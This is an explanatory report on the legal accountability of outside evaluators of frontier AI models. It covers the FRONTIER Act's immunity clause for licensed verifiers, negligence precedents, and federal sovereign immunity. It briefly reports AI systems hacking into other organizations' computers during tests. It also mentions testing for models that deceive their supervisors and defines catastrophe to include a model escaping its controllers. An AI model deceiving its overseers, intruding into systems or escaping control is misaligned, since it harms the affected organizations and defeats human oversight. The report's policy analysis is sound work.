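# Incentives of AI evaluators who bear no consequence for missed risks

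## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and what can happen to them if they miss a danger?

AI evaluators are outside organizations that test or audit an AI model, or the company that built it, and report on the risk. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable models of the day, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into computer systems, or whether the developer's safeguards work as described. Officials and customers rely on evaluators' reports because few of them could run the tests themselves.

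Sometimes a model will pass its review and later cause serious harm. The consequences for the evaluator, if any, depend on what kind of organization it is and on rules that legislators are still writing. Some of those rules would create evaluator immunity, which would stop injured people from suing the evaluator over a danger it missed.

### The kinds of evaluator

Governments do some of the testing themselves. The US testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), though many people still use the old initials. The centre seems poorly equipped for the job. ABC News' *Staff at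 the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff now report to the White House.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, as Daws reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026).

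Non-profit testers have no official powers. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish without help. Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 as a non-profit, mainly tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. Both depend on developers for access to models before release.

Commercial auditors such as Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment company, have long checked whether a client's controls match a written standard. Searching a model for a danger nobody has described yet is a different task, and a firm can check the controls perfectly and still miss the danger. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the company's chief executive, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has a stake in the answer because her firm sells the accredited services she discusses.

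The last kind of evaluator, the independent verification organization (IVO), is still mostly a proposal. An IVO would be a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that two of the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which is law, rely on IVOs. These two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would give verifiers some immunity from lawsuits. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developers use them internally or release them.

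### How the United States reviews models in December 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up U.S. federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before public release, to check for national security risks. The order described developers' participation as voluntary.

*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two cases. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the Trump administration let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At the administration's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term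 default.

Two cases in one month are too few to establish a licensing system, and the order against Anthropic concerned who could use the models, which is narrower than a general power to approve them. Still, the practice seems to have continued. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model's release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

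It is harder to establish what the government tests for. On August 3 a White House official announced that the administration had finalized voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but gave no immediate details of the metrics or how results would be reported, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. As of September 10 the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

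The secrecy makes it harder to hold testers to account. If a model cleared federal review and then helped someone disable a power grid, an outsider without access to the framework could not tell whether the testers had looked for that ability and missed it or had never been asked to look.

Private auditors became part of the system in late September, when six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in many respects as a path to self-regulation but listed questions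 it left open.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a set of them. They came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose chair is the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. In Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the list runs as follows:

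| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

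SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accepted these dates. The pledges are voluntary and, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably want to check it against.

It is also unclear who counts as a competent auditor. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working technology auditor argues for rules, reasoning that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. If that worry is right, a thorough audit costs more than a shallow one, the client cannot easily see the difference or does not mind it, and the thorough firm loses the contract.

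California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach but warns that the state must strengthen its supply of evaluation and assessment. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

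Congress has considered the same duty. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, included mandatory third-party audits. Demand for outside evaluators is therefore growing from several sources, and faster than agreement on what evaluators owe the public.

### Missed risks, false alarms and accidents during testing

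A missed risk is a serious danger that existed when the evaluator reviewed the model but was not identified in the evaluator's report. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that did not exist. Suppose a tester spends two weeks trying to get a model to write working attack software, fails, and reports that the model cannot do it. If better instructions would have gotten the model to write the software, the tester has missed a risk. If the tester instead warns that the model can write such software when it cannot, that is a false alarm, and the developer has delayed a product unnecessarily.

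A model can pass review and later cause a disaster even though the evaluator missed nothing. The evaluator may have warned of the danger and the developer released the model anyway, or the danger may have arisen later, when the developer retrained the model or connected it to new tools. Even when the evaluator does miss a danger, it may not be at fault, because testing only samples a model's behaviour. A skilled and honest team can test for months without trying the one combination of conditions that reveals the danger. Any penalty for misses will therefore partly punish bad luck, unless whoever imposes it can see how the evaluator worked.

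False alarms also come to light sooner than missed risks. A developer that has to hold back a product over a false alarm will complain the same week, and it knows the model well enough to dispute the finding. A missed risk may stay hidden for years, and if nobody exploits the weakness, the evaluator's mistake will never be discovered.

Tests can also cause harm themselves, which is different from missing a danger. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed, or faced reports, that their systems had hacked into other organizations' computers during tests. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites these events as evidence that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems. If anything, though, these tests did find a danger, by exposing outsiders to it. The legal position is also different, because a company whose computers were broken into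 can point to a definite act and to whoever ran the test. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over its system's intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone hurt by a danger that an evaluator overlooked has much more to prove, because they must show that a better review would have found the danger and that the finding would have changed what the developer did.

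### What a miss can cost the evaluator

Five things can happen to an evaluator that misses a danger. Injured people or the client can sue it. A regulator can take away its licence, if it has one. Customers can go elsewhere or, if it is a non-profit, donors can stop giving or developers can stop granting access. Its reputation can suffer, so that people give little weight to its next report. The people who did the work can lose their jobs or their standing in the field, even if the organization survives.

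These penalties vary in size and in who bears them. Damages in a lawsuit can grow with the harm, but only until the evaluator runs out of money. Losing a licence ends the business whether the harm was large or small. A ruined career hurts an individual tester, who may care about it far more than about a fine the employer pays.

The table shows how exposed each kind of evaluator is to each penalty at the end of 2026. The entries are judgements based on how the bodies operate, since no court has yet decided a case about a missed AI risk. The last row shows how the penalties would apply if a licensing bill passed.

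| Evaluator | Lawsuits | Loss of licence | Loss of business | Loss of reputation | Damage to careers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government institutes | Seldom; the law protects most official judgement | No licence exists | No customers, though budgets can shrink | Yes, if results are public | Possible, if the miss becomes public |
| Non-profit testers | Possible, but there is little money to collect | No licence exists | Donors and developers can withdraw | Yes, strongly | Yes |
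| Commercial auditors | Yes from clients; harder for outsiders | Only through accreditation, where a firm has it | Yes, though clients may prefer a lenient auditor | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed verifiers (proposed) | Limited under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes, with the same doubt about lenient auditors | Yes | Yes |

Government institutes are the most sheltered from the consequences of missing a danger. Only the risk to their reputation and their staff's careers puts much pressure on them, and both depend on outsiders learning what the institute tested and concluded. CAISSI has stopped publishing, so at present even these risks put little pressure on it. Licensed verifiers would be somewhat less exposed to lawsuits but could lose their licence. Whether that would benefit the public depends on how closely the licensing agency would watch them, and on whether it would ever revoke the licence of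 a firm that half the industry relied on.

One penalty can also lead to others. A lawsuit in the United States gives the injured party a right to demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and a regulator or journalist can learn a great deal from what this reveals. Without a lawsuit, some of the facts that would have led the evaluator to lose its licence or reputation may never surface. Other sources could reveal them, such as an official inquiry or a second team repeating the tests, but someone would have to arrange those deliberately.

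Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. A driver with full insurance, for example, may park on a street that an uninsured driver would avoid. An evaluator that nobody can sue is in a similar position, because the public is harmed by the dangers it misses. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, since an official who hopes to work for a developer one day may go easy on it without ever deciding to.

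Moral hazard would lead an evaluator to stop looking too early, while capture would lead it to soften its report of a danger it had found. Immunity from lawsuits by injured people could make either failure more likely, but an immune evaluator would still have a reputation to protect, perhaps a licence, and staff who would hate to have passed a model that caused a disaster. It is unclear whether those motives are enough to keep it looking hard for dangers when finding none would be cheaper and more welcome.

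## What immunity would proposed laws give private AI verifiers?

Section 5(q) of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan and four other sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require each "very large" developer to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which roughly five companies meet, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

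How much the immunity would take from injured people depends on what they could claim without it, which is less than one might expect.

### What injured people could claim without immunity

American negligence law does not automatically make a firm answerable to strangers. An evaluator's contract is with the developer, and the person whom the model hurts is usually not a party to it. The main way round this is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that many state courts follow, although it binds none of them. The rule covers anyone who agrees to provide a service to a client and should recognize that the service is needed to protect other people or their property. If the firm works carelessly and physical harm results, a stranger can recover in any of three situations:

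- The carelessness increased the danger.
- The firm had taken over a duty that its client owed to the stranger.
- The client or the stranger relied on the work.

An AI evaluator fits this rule only partly. A tester that overlooks a danger normally leaves the model as dangerous as before, so it is hard to show that the carelessness made things worse. It is also hard to show that the evaluator took over the developer's duty, because many courts want proof that an inspector replaced the client's own checks rather than adding to them. A victim's best argument may be reliance. The developer's reliance is enough, so a victim who had never heard of the evaluator could argue that the developer released the model because of the evaluator's report. Even then, the rule covers only physical harm to people or property. Wrecked machinery counts, but the lost profits of a business whose own equipment was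 undamaged generally do not.

Certifiers who advertise their approval are more exposed to liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman who had slipped on her kitchen floor sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had appeared in advertisements for her new shoes. The California Court of Appeal let her claim for negligent misrepresentation proceed, reasoning that Hearst had lent out its seal for profit and intended shoppers to trust it. But she had bought the shoes because of the seal, whereas a hospital whose computers are attacked by an AI model probably hasn't bought anything because of an evaluator's report.

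The leading case on purely financial losses is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on the certificate lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for mere negligence toward a lender they did not know. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, and the court held that a jury could infer fraud if the accountants had certified the books with no genuine basis for believing them.

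Evaluators can also protect themselves by contract. They commonly cap damages at the size of the fee and state that nobody except the client may rely on the report. These terms cannot take away the rights of outsiders, who never agreed to them, but they make it harder for outsiders to claim they relied on the report. An evaluator with enough bargaining power can also have the developer promise to cover whatever the evaluator owes to outsiders.

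Under current law, an injured person has a doubtful claim against a careless evaluator and a much stronger one against a dishonest evaluator. Section 5(q) would remove most claims of both kinds.

### How section 5(q) works

The immunity would cover any organization that held a federal licence when it made its assessment. The organization would keep its immunity for that assessment even if the government later revoked the licence. The clause mentions only the organization, so it is unclear whether a victim could sue the individual assessor who signed the report.

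The immunity covers "all claims for loss" that result from a catastrophic risk in a model the verifier has assessed. On a plain reading, that includes claims by the developer, who is the verifier's own client. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its controllers.

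The thresholds have the odd effect of giving a verifier more protection when a model injures more people. If a model injures 30 people, the verifier may face an ordinary negligence suit, but if the model injures 60, the verifier is immune unless its conduct was far worse than negligent. Even this is uncertain, because the definition of catastrophic risk concerns the size of the risk, not the size of the eventual loss. A verifier sued over 30 injuries would argue that the same flaw could easily have hurt hundreds, so a catastrophic risk had materialized on a smaller scale than it might have, and a court would have to decide whether that is correct.

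The one exception is that a person who suffers serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who has died, can sue if the verifier's "willful misconduct" caused the harm. The bill uses the definition of that phrase in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, which shields the makers and distributors of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, a claimant must establish that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that it was "highly probable that the harm will outweigh the benefit". The PREP Act states that this standard is stricter than any form of negligence or recklessness.

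The last part of the definition suits medicines better than AI models. A company that knowingly ships a contaminated vaccine can expect it to do more harm than good. The AI dangers in question are mostly unlikely but would have enormous consequences. Suppose a verifier discovers a 5% chance that a model will help someone cause a mass poisoning, and hides it. That is appalling conduct, but on a literal reading the claim might fail simply because the harm was never highly probable. A judge could avoid this result by weighing the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, but the wording does not make that easy.

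A claimant must then prove both the misconduct and its causal role by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard is higher than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

The claim fails if the verifier acted consistently with its duties under the bill and with the government's regulations, guidelines and recommendations, because it has then not committed willful misconduct as a matter of law. A verifier that lied could not use this defence, because the bill forbids lying. The defence would help a verifier that followed weak rules exactly and chose not to look any further. The number of such verifiers would depend on regulations that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write.

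Finally, the claimant cannot demand documents or question staff until the verifier has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. Judges often postpone this stage anyway, but the bill would require it. The claimant would need to describe the verifier's intentions convincingly before seeing any of its emails. The public, redacted version of each assessment report would help somewhat, but the bill exempts the reports and supporting materials that reach the government from freedom-of-information requests.

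### An example with $2 billion of damage

Suppose a model running without human oversight launches a cyberattack that ruins machinery at 400 factories. The damage averages $5 million per factory, or $2 billion in all, and nobody is hurt. A licensed verifier had promised to test the model for this ability, but skipped the test to meet a deadline and approved the developer's precautions. The incident is a cyberattack and the loss exceeds $1 billion, so section 5(q) applies.

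| Who has lost money | What they can recover from the verifier | What they can recover from the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory owners | Nothing | Their losses, if they prove under state law that the developer was at fault or its product defective |
| The owners' insurers | Nothing | What they paid the owners, on the same proof |
| The developer, once it has paid the others | Nothing toward those payments, though possibly its fee | Not applicable |

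The owners can still pursue their claims against the developer because the bill contains no developer safe harbour, which would reduce the developer's liability if the developer had passed a review.

If the verifier ran the test, saw the danger and deliberately left it out of the report, the factory owners would still recover nothing from the verifier, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. This is the widest gap between the bill and the older law. The court in *Ultramares* worried about ruining accountants, but it still let the lender sue for fraud.

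The immunity may affect the owners' finances less than the table suggests. If the verifier had $30 million in assets and no insurance, the owners could recover at most 1.5% of the loss from it, or $75,000 per factory. The developer would be the main source of compensation with or without section 5(q). But the clause could determine whether the verifier loses everything or nothing, so it could affect the verifier's behaviour far more than the owners' compensation.

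### What a verifier could still lose

The bill's main sanction against a bad verifier is loss of its licence. The regulations would have to list findings that require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to revoke a licence. These findings would include that the verifier misled the government about its testing plan, departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, lost its independence from the industry, or used methods that technology has made obsolete. In the example, the skipped test alone could be enough for the verifier to lose its licence.

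Under the most demanding ground for revocation, a verifier must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary need not show that the verifier was careless or that anyone was harmed. To keep its licence, the verifier must show that it identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure was due to the developer's neglect of that advice and not to any deficiency in the verifier's own work. This reverses the burden of proof in court, where the injured person has to prove nearly everything.

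On paper, a verifier immune from lawsuits would still be accountable for the risks it missed, under a stricter standard than negligence law. This weakens the claim that licensed verifiers face no consequences. But under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could defend almost any approval by pointing to large enough benefits.

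The verifier's defence might also encourage long lists of warnings. A verifier that reports every weakness it can imagine, and recommends a fix for each, has a better chance of showing later that it gave notice of the one that mattered. Some of those warnings would be false alarms, but the developer would have to respond to them all within 14 days, and might next time hire a firm that gives fewer warnings.

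Any consequence for the verifier also depends on someone discovering the miss. The Under Secretary could catch errors before any harm occurs by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, but the office probably would not have the staff to do this regularly. The bill lets the office charge developers to fund a public register but provides no fee or budget for supervising verifiers. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint in its title. The market has only about five clients, so there may also be very few verifiers, which would make an official more reluctant to close one.

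The bill does require a senior assessor to sign each report and certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material, and it bans verifiers from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. But it sets no fine for breaking that ban. The civil penalties in section 5, of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, apply only to developers, for instance when they fail to hire a verifier, deny it access or misrepresent their response to its findings. A verifier that lied could lose its licence. It might also be prosecuted, since general federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly give a government agency materially false information. Section 5(q) blocks claims for loss but would not obviously block a criminal case.

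### The compliance auditors

Section 4(c) would create a second kind of reviewer, an outside auditor, whom the immunity would not cover. Every "large" developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor each year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether that framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough. The biggest developers would need both reviews.

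The auditor would not need a licence. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the auditor to be competent, bars it and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. No clause protects the auditor from lawsuits, so existing law would apply. The auditor has the narrower and easier task of the two reviewers but would be more exposed to lawsuits, and lawyers for injured people would turn to it.

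The auditor might also be able to claim the immunity. The bill attaches it to the organization rather than to a particular piece of work, and does not expressly forbid one firm from performing both reviews. A licensed firm that had assessed the model could argue that section 5(q) also covers its mistakes in the compliance audit, since the claim would still arise from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The drafters may not have intended this, and one sentence limiting the immunity to assessments under section 5 would prevent it.

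### The revised bill and its rivals

All of this describes the July bill. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to her news release as carried by Targeted News Service. It is unclear whether the new version keeps, narrows or drops the immunity. Even if the new summary left the immunity out, that would prove little, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office for the July bill also leaves out section 5(q). That summary covers the verifiers' licences, their duty to report imminent dangers and the ban on misrepresentation, but not section 5(q), although it is one of the longer provisions on verifiers.

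There is some reason to expect that the revised bill changed the immunity provision. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, as the July bill would have done on audits and transparency. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Immunity from state-law claims also overrides state law, so a sponsor who had given up the general override might have reconsidered the immunity too. But the two provisions serve different purposes, and Trahan could easily have dropped the general override and kept the immunity.

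The rival proposals differ mainly in who would do the evaluating:

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Immunity for private verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Outside auditors; the draft also defines independent verification organizations | Not established |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Licensed verifiers, plus unlicensed compliance auditors | Yes for verifiers, no for auditors |
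| FRONTIER Act (revised, November 2026) | Independent verification organizations | Not established |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Not established |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Does not arise for the government's own staff |

The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, also from Trahan's office, predates the July bill and lists "verification organization" among the terms that the Great American AI Act would define. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act draft as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so victims would have a clearer claim against the company best able to pay. The verifier's immunity would then matter less for compensation, but developer liability would not make verifiers more careful.

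### The arguments for and against immunity

Much of the public support for the FRONTIER Act concerns verifiers in general. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensed verifiers because the law can then stay flexible as testing methods change, instead of fixing technical standards in statute. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, but still wanted improvements to the text. These points support immunity only if too few competent firms would do the work without it.

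Exposure to lawsuits could plausibly deter firms from becoming verifiers. The bill's definition of a catastrophe requires either more than 50 people dead or badly injured or more than $1 billion of damage. A verifier earning $20 million a year would need 50 years of revenue to pay a $1 billion judgment. Insurers would struggle to price the risk, since they have no history of claims and one flawed model could produce thousands of claims at once. The firms with the most to lose, such as large accounting or engineering companies, might stay away, even though they are the ones that the threat of lawsuits might have made more careful. The work could then fall to small firms that are judgment-proof, meaning that they have little to fear from a lawsuit because they could not pay the damages.

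Another problem is that the one test that would have revealed the danger looks obvious after a disaster. A jury may find it hard to imagine the hundreds of other tests that seemed equally reasonable beforehand. A verifier that expects to be judged this way has reason to fail every model or to refuse the riskiest clients, who most need checking.

These are good arguments against making verifiers pay in full for honest mistakes, but they do not justify shielding a verifier that lies. An honest firm has little reason to fear a rule against deliberate deception, and the accounting profession has survived liability for fraud since *Ultramares*. Yet Section 5(q) protects a dishonest verifier completely when the loss is only to property, and almost completely when people are hurt. A narrower clause could bar or cap negligence claims and still allow fraud claims.

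The PREP Act is also a weaker precedent for the FRONTIER Act than it first seems. Its immunity takes effect only when the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration, which covers particular products for a stated period. Congress also set up a fund for people who are seriously injured by those products and cannot sue, though critics regard it as slow and ungenerous. The FRONTIER Act would grant permanent immunity and provide no fund. Its defenders can answer that victims of an AI disaster could still sue the developer, whereas the PREP Act protects the manufacturer. This is a fair reply as long as the developer can pay and the victims can prove their case.

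Whether immunity is necessary depends largely on how many firms would refuse to work without it, which nobody has measured. Section 7 of the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and what keeps others out of the market. The first report could come as late as a year after the immunity became law.

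## Can a government evaluator be held to account for passing a dangerous model?

Federal evaluators don't need a clause like section 5(q), because nobody can sue the United States government unless Congress has agreed to it, a rule called sovereign immunity. Until 1946, someone injured by a careless federal employee could usually get compensation only by persuading Congress to pass a private bill, a law that paid that one person. Congress considered more than 1,700 such bills in 1939 and 1940, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a legal overview written for Congress (Contino and Kuersten, 2023).

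The FTCA replaced most of these bills with lawsuits. It lets people sue the United States for injury, death or property damage that a federal employee negligently caused at work, if a private person would be liable under state law for the same conduct. Someone harmed by a danger that CAISI missed would therefore face the same obstacles as someone suing a private evaluator, including section 324A. A judge would hear the case without a jury.

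The victim would then have to get past the Act's exceptions, of which there are more than a dozen. The most important one for evaluators is the exception for discretionary functions.

### When an official's choice is immune

The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) bars any claim based on a federal employee carrying out, or failing to carry out, a "discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Congress did not want judges to use damages suits to second-guess government policy.

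The U.S. Supreme Court applied the exception to safety certification in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In July 1973, a fire in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris killed 124 of the 135 people on board. Federal rules required waste bins that could contain a fire. The airline and the victims' families argued that this plane's bin could not, and that the government had been negligent in certifying the design in 1958. Nothing indicated that an inspector had ever looked at the bin. The aviation agency had fewer than 400 engineers, and one manufacturer estimated that a new wide-body design involved about 300,000 drawings and changes. The agency therefore spot-checked manufacturers' work and left most of the testing to them, as it still did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

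The Court unanimously held that the government was immune both for choosing to rely on spot checks and for its inspectors' choices about what to check. It said the agency's duty was to "promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it". In the same ruling, the Court rejected a claim over an air taxi that had caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas, killing four people. The owner recovered nothing, even though a trial court had already found that a cabin heater's fuel line violated the agency's rules and that the agency was negligent to approve it.

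Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) set a limit. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of an oral polio vaccine in 1979. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family sued over the government's decisions to license the vaccine and to release the batch that contained his dose. The government argued that such lawsuits threatened the vaccine's "continued availability", as the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, reported. It also argued that all regulatory work was immune, which the Court unanimously rejected in favour of a two-part test:

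1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed exactly what to do, there was no discretion to protect.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves public policy, such as how to divide limited staff among competing risks?

The government is immune only if the answer to both questions is yes. If officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the safety data that the regulations required, the family could sue, because officials had no choice about requiring the data. If they had received the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, immunity depended on whether that conclusion involved policy or only science, which the Court left to the trial judge.

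The claim about the batch is especially relevant to AI testing. The regulations did not require the government to check every batch, but the family alleged that officials had adopted a policy of testing them all and blocking any that failed, and had then knowingly released a bad one. The Court held that such a policy would remove the immunity, just as a regulation would, if it left officials no room for judgement.

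The U.S. Supreme Court made the exception harder to overcome in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). Thomas Gaubert, the largest shareholder in a Texas savings and loan association, sought $100 million from the government after federal regulators recommended its new managers and advised them on daily business. The Court held that the exception can protect day-to-day decisions as well as high-level ones. When the rules allow an official discretion, courts must presume that the official used it for reasons of policy. They ask whether the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", whatever the official was thinking. But the Court also said that a regulator who drives carelessly on official business is not making policy, and that some mathematical calculations may involve no judgement.

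### A federal tester that skips a test

Suppose CAISSI reviews a model that later helps an attacker disable a city's water treatment plant, and hundreds of people fall ill. CAISSI's staff had not tested whether the model could take over industrial control systems, a test that would have taken four days.

If CAISSI's guidance said that staff "should consider" this test when time allowed, the government would almost certainly be immune. The staff would have had a choice, and *Varig* protects judgements like whether to spend four days on water plants or on biological weapons, even when they are bad ones.

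The outcome is less clear if a tester simply forgot to run a test. *Gaubert* seems to protect the government even then, because someone could have skipped the test for a policy reason. Some lower courts have resisted this reading. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court let a prisoner sue after a cable on a weight machine snapped, because the inspector might have been lazy or inattentive rather than making a policy choice.

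If a binding regulation required the test before CAISSI could issue a report, then under *Berkovitz* the exception would not protect the government. The table extends the example to other mistakes.

| What the tester did | Is the government immune under this exception? |
| --- | --- |
| Skipped an optional test to make time for others | Yes |
| Forgot an optional test | Probably, though courts disagree |
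| Skipped a required test | No |
| Ran a required test but miscalculated the score | Probably not |
| Ran a required test and wrongly judged the safeguards "adequate" | Probably |
| Ran a weak required test exactly as written | Yes |

An agency can widen its immunity by writing vague rules. The government is much safer from lawsuits if the agency's testing manual uses "may" and "where appropriate" instead of "must". Adding a few strict phrases to a loose manual may not help victims, because courts look at the whole document, as Contino and Kuersten explain. An agency's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the commitments that would make its testing dependable.

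Secrecy makes this worse, because a victim has to know that an internal rule exists before using it to overcome the immunity. The White House had still not released its testing framework in September 2026. A court can order the government to hand over such documents, but under *Gaubert* the victim's complaint must first allege facts that would take the case outside the exception.

A drawback of strict rules is that they can require tests that don't predict harm, as later polio cases illustrate. Regulations required the government to check that the vaccine did not cause too much nerve damage in monkeys. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. St. Louis University* (2003) recounts how other victims won their cases after *Berkovitz* because officials had approved vaccine grown from virus that exceeded the limits. But the government rewrote the monkey-test rules in 1991, partly because studies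 had found no link between the monkeys' scores and polio in people. A required test for AI models could become obsolete much faster, and staff might keep running it mainly to avoid being sued.

Even when the government is not immune from suit, the victim must prove that its mistake caused the harm. In the St. Louis case, a baby, Danny Callahan, was paralysed after receiving vaccine from one of the wrongly approved virus stocks. The university whose staff had treated him paid a $16 million judgment and sued the government for a share. A trial judge agreed that Danny would never have received the dose if officials had followed their rules. The Fourth Circuit held that this was not enough under Missouri law, which also requires the injury to be a reasonable and probable consequence of the mistake. The people who drank the contaminated water would have a similar problem, and would also have to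 show that the missing test would have revealed the danger.

The Supreme Court has shown little sign of narrowing the exception. In June 2025, in a case about a raid on the wrong house, it ruled 9–0 that a special provision for claims against law enforcement officers does not override the exception (SCOTUSblog, *Martin v. United States*, 2025). Harvey (2026), in *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception*, argues that in law enforcement cases the government should have to prove that the exception applies, and that the exception should not cover operational staff who have no authority to make policy. Justice Antonin Scalia had proposed something similar in *Gaubert*. Applied to AI testing, this limit would keep the immunity for a director's decision to cancel a whole category of tests but remove it for an engineer's decision to skip a single test.

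### Misleading reports and harm abroad

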